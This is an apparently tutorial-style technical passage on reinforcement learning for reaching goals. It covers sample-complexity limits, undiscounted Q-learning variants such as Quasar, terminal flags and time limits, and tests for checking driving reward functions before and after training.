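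Suppose, as in the earlier queue example, that an agent reaches the goal with probability p on each step and otherwise stays where it is. If p is one in a million, a learner that samples 1,000 steps has a 99.9% chance of never seeing the agent reach the goal. That chance is still about 37% after a million steps, and falls to 1% only after about 4.6 million. No fixed number of steps is enough for every p, because if p is small enough, the learner will almost certainly not see the agent reach the goal in that many steps.

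Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use a similar example in which the agent has a choice. One action leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to failure with probability p, and otherwise both leave the agent where it is. The best policy succeeds with probability 1, but the learner doesn't know which action is which. Until it sees the agent move, it can only guess, so in at least one of the two possible versions it picks a bad policy at least half the time. The chance of seeing no move in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep the overall chance of a bad policy at or below δ, the learner therefore needs

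½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, so N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is 16 samples if p is 0.1 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million.

The standard finite-sample guarantee is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. After N samples, the learned policy must be within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. The bound above grows without limit as p shrinks, so no algorithm can give this guarantee for reaching a goal, even with a simulator that lets it sample any action in any state. More generally, Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL task is PAC-learnable exactly when a run's success or failure can always be determined within some fixed number of steps. Reaching a goal therefore becomes learnable if the task sets a deadline, such as 100 steps.

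They also tested existing algorithms, including Q-learning with the two-discount reward, on the two-action example. As they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that PAC learning is impossible for safety tasks, in which the agent must never enter certain states, and they note that the proof can be adapted to reachability. In their example, the agent can stay in one room or move permanently to another. One room is safe, and the other has a tiny chance of failure on every step. The example has two versions, which differ in which room is dangerous. Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed to output at most N bad policies in either version. If failure is rare enough, the first 2N + 1 samples will probably be the same in both versions, and so will the first 2N + 1 policies. At most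 N of these can be bad in each version, so at least one must be good in both. But no policy is good in both, because one that stays safe in one version will almost certainly fail in the other.

### Knowledge that restores a guarantee

PAC learning becomes possible if the learner knows a lower bound p_min on all the positive transition probabilities. An action that can leave a region then does so with probability at least p_min each time, and n samples miss the exit with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. To keep this below δ, the learner needs

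n ≥ log δ / log(1 − p_min).

In the running example, p_min is 0.02, so if the agent waits 228 times at the start and stays there every time, the learner can be 99% confident that waiting there never leads to another state.

Alur and colleagues also cite an algorithm with a PAC guarantee for learners that know which transitions are possible. Yang and colleagues say its guarantee depends on how long the MDP takes to reach a steady state. A learner that knows which transitions are possible can tell which regions have exits, but if exits are rare and can lead to either the goal or failure, it still needs to see many of them to estimate the probability of each outcome.

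An algorithm can also give a weaker guarantee. For example, it can run for a fixed time and report a bound on how far its policy might be from the best. That bound can be as large as 1, which is uninformative because it holds for every policy.

### Guessing the smallest probability

The staged method of Palasamudram and colleagues guesses p_min and keeps lowering the guess. At stage k, the guess p_k, the tolerance ε_k and the allowed failure probability δ_k are all 1/2ᵏ. Each stage has four steps:

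1. Simulate a number of runs, mostly following the previous stage's policy but sometimes choosing a random action, and count the transitions.
2. End a run when it reaches the goal or seems stuck in an end component. The test for being stuck uses the formula for n above, with p_k in place of p_min.
3. Collapse the end components and calculate lower and upper bounds on the values.
4. Output the policy that looks best under these bounds.

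The bounds allow for sampling error by subtracting a margin from each observed frequency. The lower bound assigns the leftover probability a value of 0, and the upper bound assigns it a value of 1. Suppose 900 of 1,000 attempts at the short route reach the goal and 100 crash. At 99% confidence per transition, the margin is about 0.05, so the bounds are about 0.85 and 0.95.

Early stages can misclassify a region with a rare exit as having none. Once p_k is no larger than p_min, enough runs per stage make the policy ε_k-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ_k. When ε_k is also smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, an ε_k-optimal policy is optimal. In the running example, both conditions hold from stage 6, where all three parameters are 1/64. The chance of a wrong policy at that stage or any later one is at most 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/32.

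For any finite MDP, these failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages produce a suboptimal policy. This is consistent with the impossibility results because the learner cannot determine whether it has reached the stage after which every policy it produces is optimal.

The worst-case bounds are far too conservative to be practical. Palasamudram and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap between policies, which is about 10⁻²⁷⁷ for the running example, although the true gap is 0.08. Their estimate of how often a run sees the rarest transition is just as conservative. If actions are random 10% of the time, stage 6 of the running example would need more than 10⁷² runs.

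The implementation includes practical adjustments and performs much better than these numbers would lead one to expect. Across nine standard verification benchmarks, with ten trials each, the median stage at which the policy's success probability settled was stage 2. On one benchmark, the dining philosophers problem, the value bounds only began to close around stage 16.

### Q-learning without a discount

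The staged method builds a model that keeps a count for every observed combination of state, action and next state. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) introduces Quasar, which stores only an estimated value Q(s, a) and a visit count for each state-action pair. On a benchmark with 27,766 states and 45,636 state-action pairs, a full transition table could have over a billion entries.

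Quasar is standard Q-learning with the discount removed and the terminal values clamped. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose the step sizes α, an exploration rate and a stopping threshold η.
2. Set Q(s, a) and the visit count N(s, a) to 0 for every non-terminal state s.
3. Set Q to 1 at the goals and 0 at all other terminal states. Never update these values.
4. Start an episode at the initial state.
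5. Choose a random action with probability equal to the exploration rate. Otherwise choose an action with the highest Q.
6. Observe the next state s′ and add 1 to N(s, a).
7. Replace Q(s, a) with Q(s, a) + α[max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)], where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.
8. Continue from s′ until the episode reaches a terminal state.
9. Start another episode unless the largest change to any Q value in this one was below η.

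Information about success comes only from the fixed values in step 3. With α = 1/N(s, a), the estimate for the short route is the fraction of attempts that reached the goal, such as 0.9 after nine successes and one crash.

The stopping rule in step 9 is unreliable. If the first episode ends in a crash, every update leaves Q at 0, so the largest change is 0 and the algorithm stops. The convergence theorem assumes that the algorithm runs forever. Chang and Bansal stopped their experimental runs by comparing the estimates with the true values, which a real learner would not have.

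### Time to termination in place of a discount

The usual proof that Q-learning converges needs a discount to shrink the largest error at every exact update. Chang and Bansal instead divide the error at each state s by T(s), the longest expected time to termination from s under any policy. Each step uses up one unit of that time, so for every action

Σ P(s′ | s, a) T(s′) ≤ T(s) − 1, summed over the non-terminal states s′.

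Suppose the error at every state s is at most e · T(s). After an exact update, the error at s is at most the average of its successors' previous errors, which is at most e · (T(s) − 1). The update therefore multiplies the largest ratio of error to T by at most 1 − 1/T_max, where T_max is the largest T.

In the worked chain, T is 1.875 for state a and 1.75 for state b. If both estimates start at 0, the ratios of error to T are 0.333 and 0.371. One exact update raises the estimates to 0.3 and 0.4, and the ratios fall to 0.173 and 0.143. The update multiplies the largest ratio by exactly 1 − 1/1.875, or about 0.467.

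A learner cannot make exact updates because it sees one sampled next state instead of the average over all of them. The resulting noise has mean zero and magnitude at most 1. Q still converges to the correct values with probability 1 if the learner tries every action infinitely often and the step sizes for each action have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. Once every error in Q is less than half the smallest gap in value between a best action and a worse one, choosing the action with the highest Q gives an optimal policy.

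The learner doesn't need to know T_max, but the speed of convergence depends on it. In the example with two actions and p equal to one in a million, T_max is a million and the factor is 0.999999. Quasar's guarantee applies to this example only in the limit.

If the agent can wait at the start forever, T_max is infinite, the factor becomes 1 and the proof fails. The algorithm can fail too, because waiting again has the same value as taking the long route, so a greedy policy may choose to wait. In a cycle of states with no exit, an episode would never end. Quasar therefore requires an MDP with no end components among its non-terminal states. Other MDPs need their end components collapsed first. To do this with certainty, the learner must know which actions can never leave a region, and samples cannot prove that. Chang and Bansal call the extension to arbitrary MDPs the most pressing next step.

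### The order of the updates

A step size of 1/N satisfies the theorem's conditions, but learning with it can be extremely slow. On the long route, the value of the goal moves back only one place per trip, and each place's estimate is an average that includes the zeros from before the value reached it. The estimate at the start would take more than 100 billion trips on average to exceed 0.9, the value of the short route. With a step size of 1/N^0.7, which also satisfies the conditions, it would take only about 1,300 trips.

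Chang and Bansal's second version, Quasar-BR, keeps the step size of 1/N but stores a whole episode and then updates from the last step back to the first. The first update of each estimate has step size 1, so one successful episode carries the value 1 back to the start.

The first outcome then strongly affects the estimates. If the first trip on the long route crashes, which happens 2% of the time, every estimate stays at 0. On the second trip the step size is ½, so even if the agent succeeds, the estimate halves at each place back toward the start, where it is about one in a million.

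### The benchmark comparison

Chang and Bansal compared both versions with the staged method on the same nine benchmarks. They ran each method five times per benchmark, for up to 36 hours per run. Quasar chose its actions uniformly at random. Three of the benchmarks contained end components, which the researchers collapsed beforehand. The table shows the median final error in the value of the initial state.

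| Benchmark | Fewest steps to the goal | True value | Quasar-BR | Quasar, ordinary order | Staged method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 2 | 1 | < 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00013 | 0.0069 |
| philosophers.3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.000015 | 0.020 |
| rabin.3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.000017 | 0.0072 |
| ij.10 | 9 | 1 | < 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| consensus.2 | 12 | 1 | < 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 | 0.039 |
| firewire | 76 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
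| pacman (collapsed) | 7 | 0.551 | 0.00001 | 0.00016 | 0.062 |
| zeroconf (collapsed) | 17 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.065 |
| csma (collapsed) | 47 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.041 |

Quasar-BR had the smallest error on every benchmark except zeroconf, where the two versions of Quasar tied. Quasar-BR needed at most 215 samples on the six benchmarks with value 1. The staged method brought its error below 0.01 and kept it there on only two benchmarks, after 28 million and 930 million samples. The ordinary order failed when the goal was far away. On firewire, its estimate was still 0 after 280 million samples, although every episode had reached the goal.

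However, the six benchmarks with value 1 are a weak test. Chang and Bansal explain the fast results on them with a theorem for MDPs in which every reachable terminal state is a goal. Without end components, every policy in such an MDP succeeds with probability 1, so all policies are equally good and a single success gives the right value. On zeroconf, the error equals the true value, as it would if the estimate had stayed at 0. The most informative benchmarks are therefore pacman and csma, where Quasar-BR needed about 10,000 and 10 million samples, respectively, to bring its error below 0.01.

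The comparison also measures values rather than policies. The staged method produces lower and upper bounds, and the researchers used the midpoint as its estimate. If the true value is 1 and the bounds are 0.76 and 1, the midpoint is off by 0.12 even though the upper bound is exact. The method's policy may already be optimal while the bounds are still that far apart, since in its own experiments good policies appeared long before the bounds converged.

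### Terminal flags in deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network in place of the table and usually gives a reward of 1 for entering the goal instead of fixing the goal's value at 1. Each update moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + (1 − d) · max Q(s′, a′),

where the terminal flag d is 1 if s′ is terminal and 0 otherwise. The flag replaces the next value with zero, so the target is 1 on reaching the goal and 0 on crashing, as in Quasar.

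A designer can instead represent the absorbing state explicitly and keep updating its value, which is useful if the agent should receive rewards there. But if there are no rewards there and no discounting, the designer still has to hold the state's value at 0, because a network's output for it can drift.

The table shows how several mistakes affect a single update on the long route. The current estimate is 0.98 and the step size is 0.1. The crash and the goal follow the last step of the route, and the time limit interrupts a run halfway along it.

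| Event | Treatment | Target | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Flag set | 0 | 0.882 |
| Crash | No flag, and the network gives the crash a value of 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.912 |
| Goal | Reward 1, flag set | 1 | 0.982 |
| Goal | Reward 1, no flag, and the goal's value also fixed at 1 | 2 | 1.082 |
| Time limit | No flag, next value 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Time limit | Flag set, as if the agent had failed | 0 | 0.882 |

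Lowering the estimated value to 0.882 is correct after a crash, because successes on other trips balance out the drop, but it is a mistake after a time limit, because the agent was still on its way to the goal.

### Time limits

Training episodes often have a time limit so that the agent restarts regularly and sees more of the environment. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes limits used only for training from deadlines that are part of the task.

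If the time limit is only for training, the update at a cut-off should use the estimated value of the last state, as it does after any other step. Suppose episodes start at random places along the long route and stop after 10 steps. For each of the ten places from 2 to 11 steps before the goal, one visit in ten is cut off on the next step. If the learner treats these cut-offs as failures, the estimate shrinks by a tenth at each of these places and settles at 0.98 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.34 at the start of the route. The short route is never cut off and keeps its value of 0.9, so the learner prefers it. With the correct update, the estimate for the long route settles at its true value of 0.98.

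Pardo and colleagues found that the correct update made a large difference in practice. With it, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, trained in episodes of only 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million. The update also helped learners that store and reuse old transitions. If such a learner treats time limits as failures, its old data become misleading, because how often episodes are cut off in a given state changes as the policy changes. In a grid world, larger stores of old data badly slowed learning when time limits were treated as failures, but the size of the store had almost no effect with the correct update.

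If the deadline belongs to the task, running out of time is a real failure and its value should be 0. The agent's input must then include the time left, because the best action can depend on it. In an example by Pardo and colleagues, a car is stuck in a queue and must reach an exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a collision with probability 0.1. If neither happens, assume the car stays where it is. When the car is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better because it reaches the exit with probability 0.8, compared with 0.5 for staying in the queue. With two steps left, staying in the queue first is better because it gives a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, while overtaking first gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. A learner whose input omits the remaining time has to use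 the same rule in both situations.

A training limit can also interrupt an agent that is stuck, such as one circling a roundabout with no exit. The roundabout's value should then be 0, but the correct update for a training limit preserves whatever value the network has given it, such as 0.2. Treating the time limit as a failure would pull that value down to 0, but would also lower the value of the long route. Both stuck and slow agents can reach the time limit, so a designer who knows that the roundabout has no exit should mark it as terminal.

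## Checking a reward before and after training

Even a perfect learner finds the wrong policy if the reward ranks policies in the wrong order, and training is a slow way to discover the mistake. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) compares rewards for simulated people who point, track and type. It reports on over 500 trained policies, and training a single policy could take 12 to 72 hours. A designer can catch many faults before training by calculating the returns of a few imagined runs.

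### Ranking the endings

Suppose a task takes 50 steps. The agent receives 10 for reaching the goal and −20 for crashing, and it pays 0.1 for every step, without discounting. It can also stop at once for a return of 0. The first check goes as follows:

1. List the ways a run can end: the goal, each kind of failure, a time limit, and never ending at all.
2. Calculate the return of a typical run for each.
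3. Compare the order of the returns with the intended order.

| Ending | Return |
|---|---|
| Goal after 50 steps | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Stop at once | 0 |
| Time limit after 200 steps | −20 |
| Crash on the first step | −20.1 |
| Crash after 50 steps | −20 − 5 = −25 |
| Never ending | −∞ |

Reaching the goal gives the highest return, and stopping gives a higher return than crashing, as the designer probably intended. But waiting for the time limit gives only a slightly higher return than crashing immediately. With a limit of 300 steps, waiting would return −30, so an agent that couldn't stop would get a higher return by crashing.

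If the only aim is to reach the goal, the intended order puts the goal first and ties everything else below it. This reward does not produce that stricter order.

### Finding the indifference point

The order alone does not show how much risk the reward tolerates. Let G be the return of a successful run, F the return of a failed one and S the return of a safe alternative. Attempting the task and taking the alternative have equal value when pG + (1 − p)F = S, so the indifference point is

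p = (S − F)/(G − F).

In the example, if the step cost applies to all 50 steps whether the agent succeeds or fails, the break-even success rate is 25/30, or about 0.83. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time averages −1 per attempt and does better to stop, while one that succeeds 90% of the time averages 2 and does better to try.

The designer then has to decide whether one crash in six attempts is acceptable. If the agent should attempt the task only when it succeeds at least 99% of the time, the crash penalty has to rise from 20 to 490. If the designer only wants the highest chance of success, an indifference point of 0.83 is far too high, because the agent would never attempt a task where the best policy succeeds 70% of the time. Removing the crash penalty lowers the indifference point to 0.5, and it reaches 0 only if the designer also removes the step cost.

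The indifference point depends somewhat on the assumptions. It falls slightly, to 0.82, if crashes happen halfway. It rises to 0.88 if the learner discounts by 0.99 per step, because discounting shrinks the rewards at the end more than the costs along the way. The learner acts on the discounted figure, so the designer should calculate the indifference point both with and without discounting. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* treats discounting as a source of misalignment in its own right.

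### What published driving rewards would accept

These two tests come from Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, which proposes eight checks. Failing any of the first four means that the reward has a flaw, while failing one of the last four is only a warning:

1. The reward guides behaviour without a guarantee that the guidance is harmless.
2. It ranks two runs differently from the way people do.
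3. Its indifference point implies the wrong tolerance of risk.
4. Trained policies exploit a loophole in it.
5. It leaves out an outcome that matters.
6. It counts the same outcome twice.
7. The designer tuned it by trial and error until the agent behaved well.
8. The published description omits the reward, the discount factor, the ending conditions or the length of a time step.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in depth, often by writing to their authors. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the returns for a successful drive, a drive that goes well until a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. The table shows three of those seven, followed by the two that passed.

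| Reward | Success | Crash halfway | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, a driving simulator | 1,003 | 501 | 0 |
| Driving through a roundabout | 1,225 | 601.5 | −50 |
| Choosing high-level manoeuvres | 549.6 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 |
| Crossing an intersection with a blocked view | 0.8 | −10.1 | −1 |
| LeTS-Drive, driving through crowds | −31.4 | −2,342 | −120 |

The CARLA reward gives 1 per metre and subtracts only 0.00002 for the worst possible collision damage. Because crashing late earns more than staying parked, this reward can favour a policy that never completes the route over one that often does. On a 1,000-metre route, a policy that always crashes after 900 metres would earn about 901, while one that completes the route 60% of the time and otherwise stays parked would earn about 602.

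Even without crashes, rewarding progress can fail to distinguish a policy that sometimes reaches the destination from one that never does. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. Both make the same average progress, but the first car never reaches the destination, while the second reaches it with probability 0.5.

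The two rewards that passed the first test have indifference points of 0.83 for the intersection and 0.96 for LeTS-Drive. (The paper's appendix prints a crash return of −515.71 for LeTS-Drive, which would give 0.82. That figure omits the part of the penalty that grows with speed. Including it gives the −2,342 in the table and the 0.96 that the paper reports.)

To compare these rewards with human driving, Knox and colleagues convert the indifference points into kilometres per collision. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for each crash, plus half a trip that ends in the crash. The result is 0.11 km for the intersection and 1.02 km for LeTS-Drive. For all nine rewards, the distance is shorter than the paper's estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under LeTS-Drive, the most cautious of them, driving would score higher than parking for a policy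 that crashes 2,000 times as often as that teenager.

The human figures are rough because they include only police-reported collisions, and the drunk-driving estimate multiplies the ordinary rate for that age group by 37. The conversion also depends on the length of the task, which is only 40 metres for LeTS-Drive. One of the seven rewards that failed the first test was for a racing game. Knox and colleagues ignored discounting, assumed a 1 km route where they could not establish the length, and resolved doubts in favour of successful driving. They expect the qualitative results to hold under other reasonable assumptions. That seems right for the CARLA reward, because its collision penalty would have to be millions of times larger to change the order.

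The intersection result is less robust. It assumes a 20-second time limit and a penalty of 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Another version of the task has a 60-second limit, where staying parked would return −3 instead of −1. If the drive took as long as before, the indifference point would fall from 0.83 to 0.65.

Knox and colleagues accept that a heavy collision penalty can teach an unskilled agent not to move, but argue that the true reward should not depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest starting from a better policy or gradually raising the collision penalty to its true size.

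### Later tests and later rewards

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns the ordering test into a score. A person ranks pairs of runs, or pairs of random mixtures of runs, and the score measures how closely the returns agree with those rankings. It ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs on which the returns and the person agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs.

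In the driving example, success returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A mixture of 90% successes and 10% crashes has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. An expert who considers a 10% risk of crashing unacceptable would reverse that pair. The reward would then agree with the expert on five of the six pairs and score 0.67. Lowering the crash return to −100 would reduce the mixture's expected return to −1 and raise the score to 1. Without the mixture, both rewards would score 1, so a designer who cares about risk has to include mixtures in the comparison.

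Eleven practitioners tried the score while choosing rewards for a small test problem. Muslimani and colleagues report that practitioners chose rewards that trained good policies 41% more often when they had the score, and that 82% of them preferred having it. The results are encouraging, but eleven people and one problem are a small sample.

Typical runs can also miss faults that appear only in unusual situations. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for environments that expose flaws in a proposed reward. One of the most useful was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the reward led the car to crash. The search worked better than choosing environments because they looked difficult.

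Driving rewards published since the review by Knox and colleagues still fail the ordering test. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives 1.5 per unit of distance, −5 for a collision and 10 for arriving, plus a small reward for speed. A car that drives four units and then crashes therefore earns more than a parked one. In *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the collision penalty is at most 20 and never more than half of what the car has earned so far. A car that has earned 30 loses 15, so a collision never cancels all the reward earned before it.

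A reward that fails the test can still lead to good learning. *CaRL* (2025) rewards only the share of the route completed and ends the episode at a collision. If the collision has no other penalty, crashing halfway earns 0.5 and staying parked earns 0. Yet this simple reward outperformed a more complex one when training used large batches of data. A car that can continue safely has no reason to crash, because it would lose the reward for the rest of the route. Ranking a crash above staying parked matters when the car has to choose between a risky drive and no drive.

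*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) calculates returns over stretches of 3.2 seconds. If a collision occurs, −5 replaces the return for that whole stretch. Progress within the stretch therefore cannot offset the crash, although progress in earlier stretches still counts towards the run.

Language models now write many candidate rewards, which makes tests that take little compute more useful. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes systems that test candidates on recorded runs and reject unsuitable ones before training again.

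### Measuring the trained policy

After training, the average return is a poor measure of how often the agent succeeds. With a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, −20 for crashing and −0.1 per step, a policy that reaches the goal in 90% of runs and crashes in the rest has an average return of 2 if its runs average 50 steps. A policy that reaches the goal in only 40% of runs, also in 50 steps on average, and stops at once in the rest has the same average return.

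The designer should therefore freeze the policy, switch off exploration, run it on fresh episodes and count successes, failures and unfinished runs separately. Suppose 830 of 1,000 runs reach the goal, 120 crash and 50 hit the time limit. With n runs and an observed success rate q, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

q ± 1.96 √(q(1 − q)/n),

which here runs from 0.807 to 0.853. That is the interval for success within the time limit. Without a limit, some of the 50 unfinished runs might have succeeded, so the rate in this sample could be anything from 0.83 to 0.88. More runs narrow the confidence interval but do not settle what would have happened to the unfinished ones. For that, the designer needs a longer limit or a proof that those runs were stuck.

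The formula fails when a count is zero, because it gives an interval of zero width. If 300 runs contain no crash, the designer can be 95% confident only that the crash rate is below about 1%.

Average completion times can also hide failures. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* records a trial that times out as taking the full four seconds. A policy that finishes half its trials in one second and never finishes the rest would therefore average 2.5 seconds, the same as one that always finishes in 2.5. The study also reports success rates, which distinguish the two. *RF-Agent* (2026), a system in which a language model rewrites rewards, also tracks success rates and episode lengths alongside the parts of the reward.

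If a model is available, the designer can fix the policy and calculate its exact reachability probability from the resulting Markov chain. This removes sampling error and the time limit, but any errors in the model remain.

The designer can also check the learner's value estimates. With a goal-only reward, they should be 0 in every known failure region, which the designer can test by giving the network states from, for example, a roundabout with no exit. Without discounting, the estimate at the start should also match the measured success rate. If the estimate is 0.95 and the measured rate is 0.83, the estimate of the chance of reaching the goal is too high, even if the learner's values satisfy the Bellman equation almost perfectly.

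### A recent reward examined

In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train neural networks to control agents that cannot observe the full state. They then replace each network with a finite-state controller, a small policy with a few memory states that a model checker can analyse exactly.

In the target-reaching tasks, the agent receives 40 on arrival and nothing else. The size of this reward does not affect the ranking of policies. Hudák and colleagues do not penalize failure because penalties usually make policies too conservative. The reward passes both tests for reachability because every ending except the target returns 0 and the indifference point against giving up is 0.

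The discount factor of 0.995 distorts the objective. A route that succeeds 60% of the time would score higher than one that succeeds 98% of the time but arrives 100 steps later. Hudák and colleagues chose 0.995 after finding that 0.99 significantly changed the best solution and 0.999 made learning unstable.

The evaluation avoids this distortion by using the original undiscounted objective. On a drone task with 520,000 states, the networks reached the target in about 61% of simulated runs, while the extracted controllers' probability of reaching it, calculated exactly, was about 0.58. The difference of 0.03 does not measure simulation error alone, because the two figures describe different policies and the simulations counted every run cut off after about 600 steps as a failure, whereas the exact calculation has no time limit.

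Some of their other tasks combine reaching a target with collecting rewards or avoiding penalties on the way. The reward for arriving in these tasks is between 160 and 400, and one task, called "avoid", also has a penalty of 10 when the time limit ends a run. After discounting over 600 steps, that penalty is worth only about 0.5 at the start, compared with up to 400 for arriving, so it probably has little influence on early decisions. Hudák and colleagues report that the agent may do nothing if the rewards are too small and may ignore important parts of the task if they are too large. Calculating the returns for a few possible endings would show roughly where each problem begins.

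### From symptoms to causes

Several faults can produce the same behaviour, so the table pairs each symptom with a way to narrow down the cause.

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent waits or circles and rarely crashes | Failure penalty too large, survival reward, or a loop that ties with the best action | Compare the indifference point with the current success rate, then look for ties |
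| The agent crashes on purpose | Step costs that stop at the crash | Compare an immediate crash with waiting for the time limit |
| The agent takes a short, risky route | Discounting or step costs | Recalculate both routes without them |
| The return is high but few runs succeed | Rewards for progress or survival, or a loophole | Watch the failed runs with the highest returns |
| Values are above 0 in a failure region, under a goal-only reward | Missing terminal flag, or values that drifted or started too high | Clamp the region and see whether the values elsewhere fall |
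| Values exceed 1, under a goal reward of 1 | Goal counted twice, or an overestimating network | Inspect the target of an update that enters the goal |
| Values are too low far from the goal | Time limit treated as failure, or discounting | Lengthen the episodes and compare |
| Every value stays at 0 | The agent has never reached the goal, or successes have not spread back | Count the successes in the training data |

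A designer who finds one of these faults should correct the cause rather than adjust numbers until the behaviour looks right. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm, training time and environment used for the tuning. It is safer to repeat the ordering and indifference tests after every change, and to measure the final policy on episodes that were not used to choose the reward.
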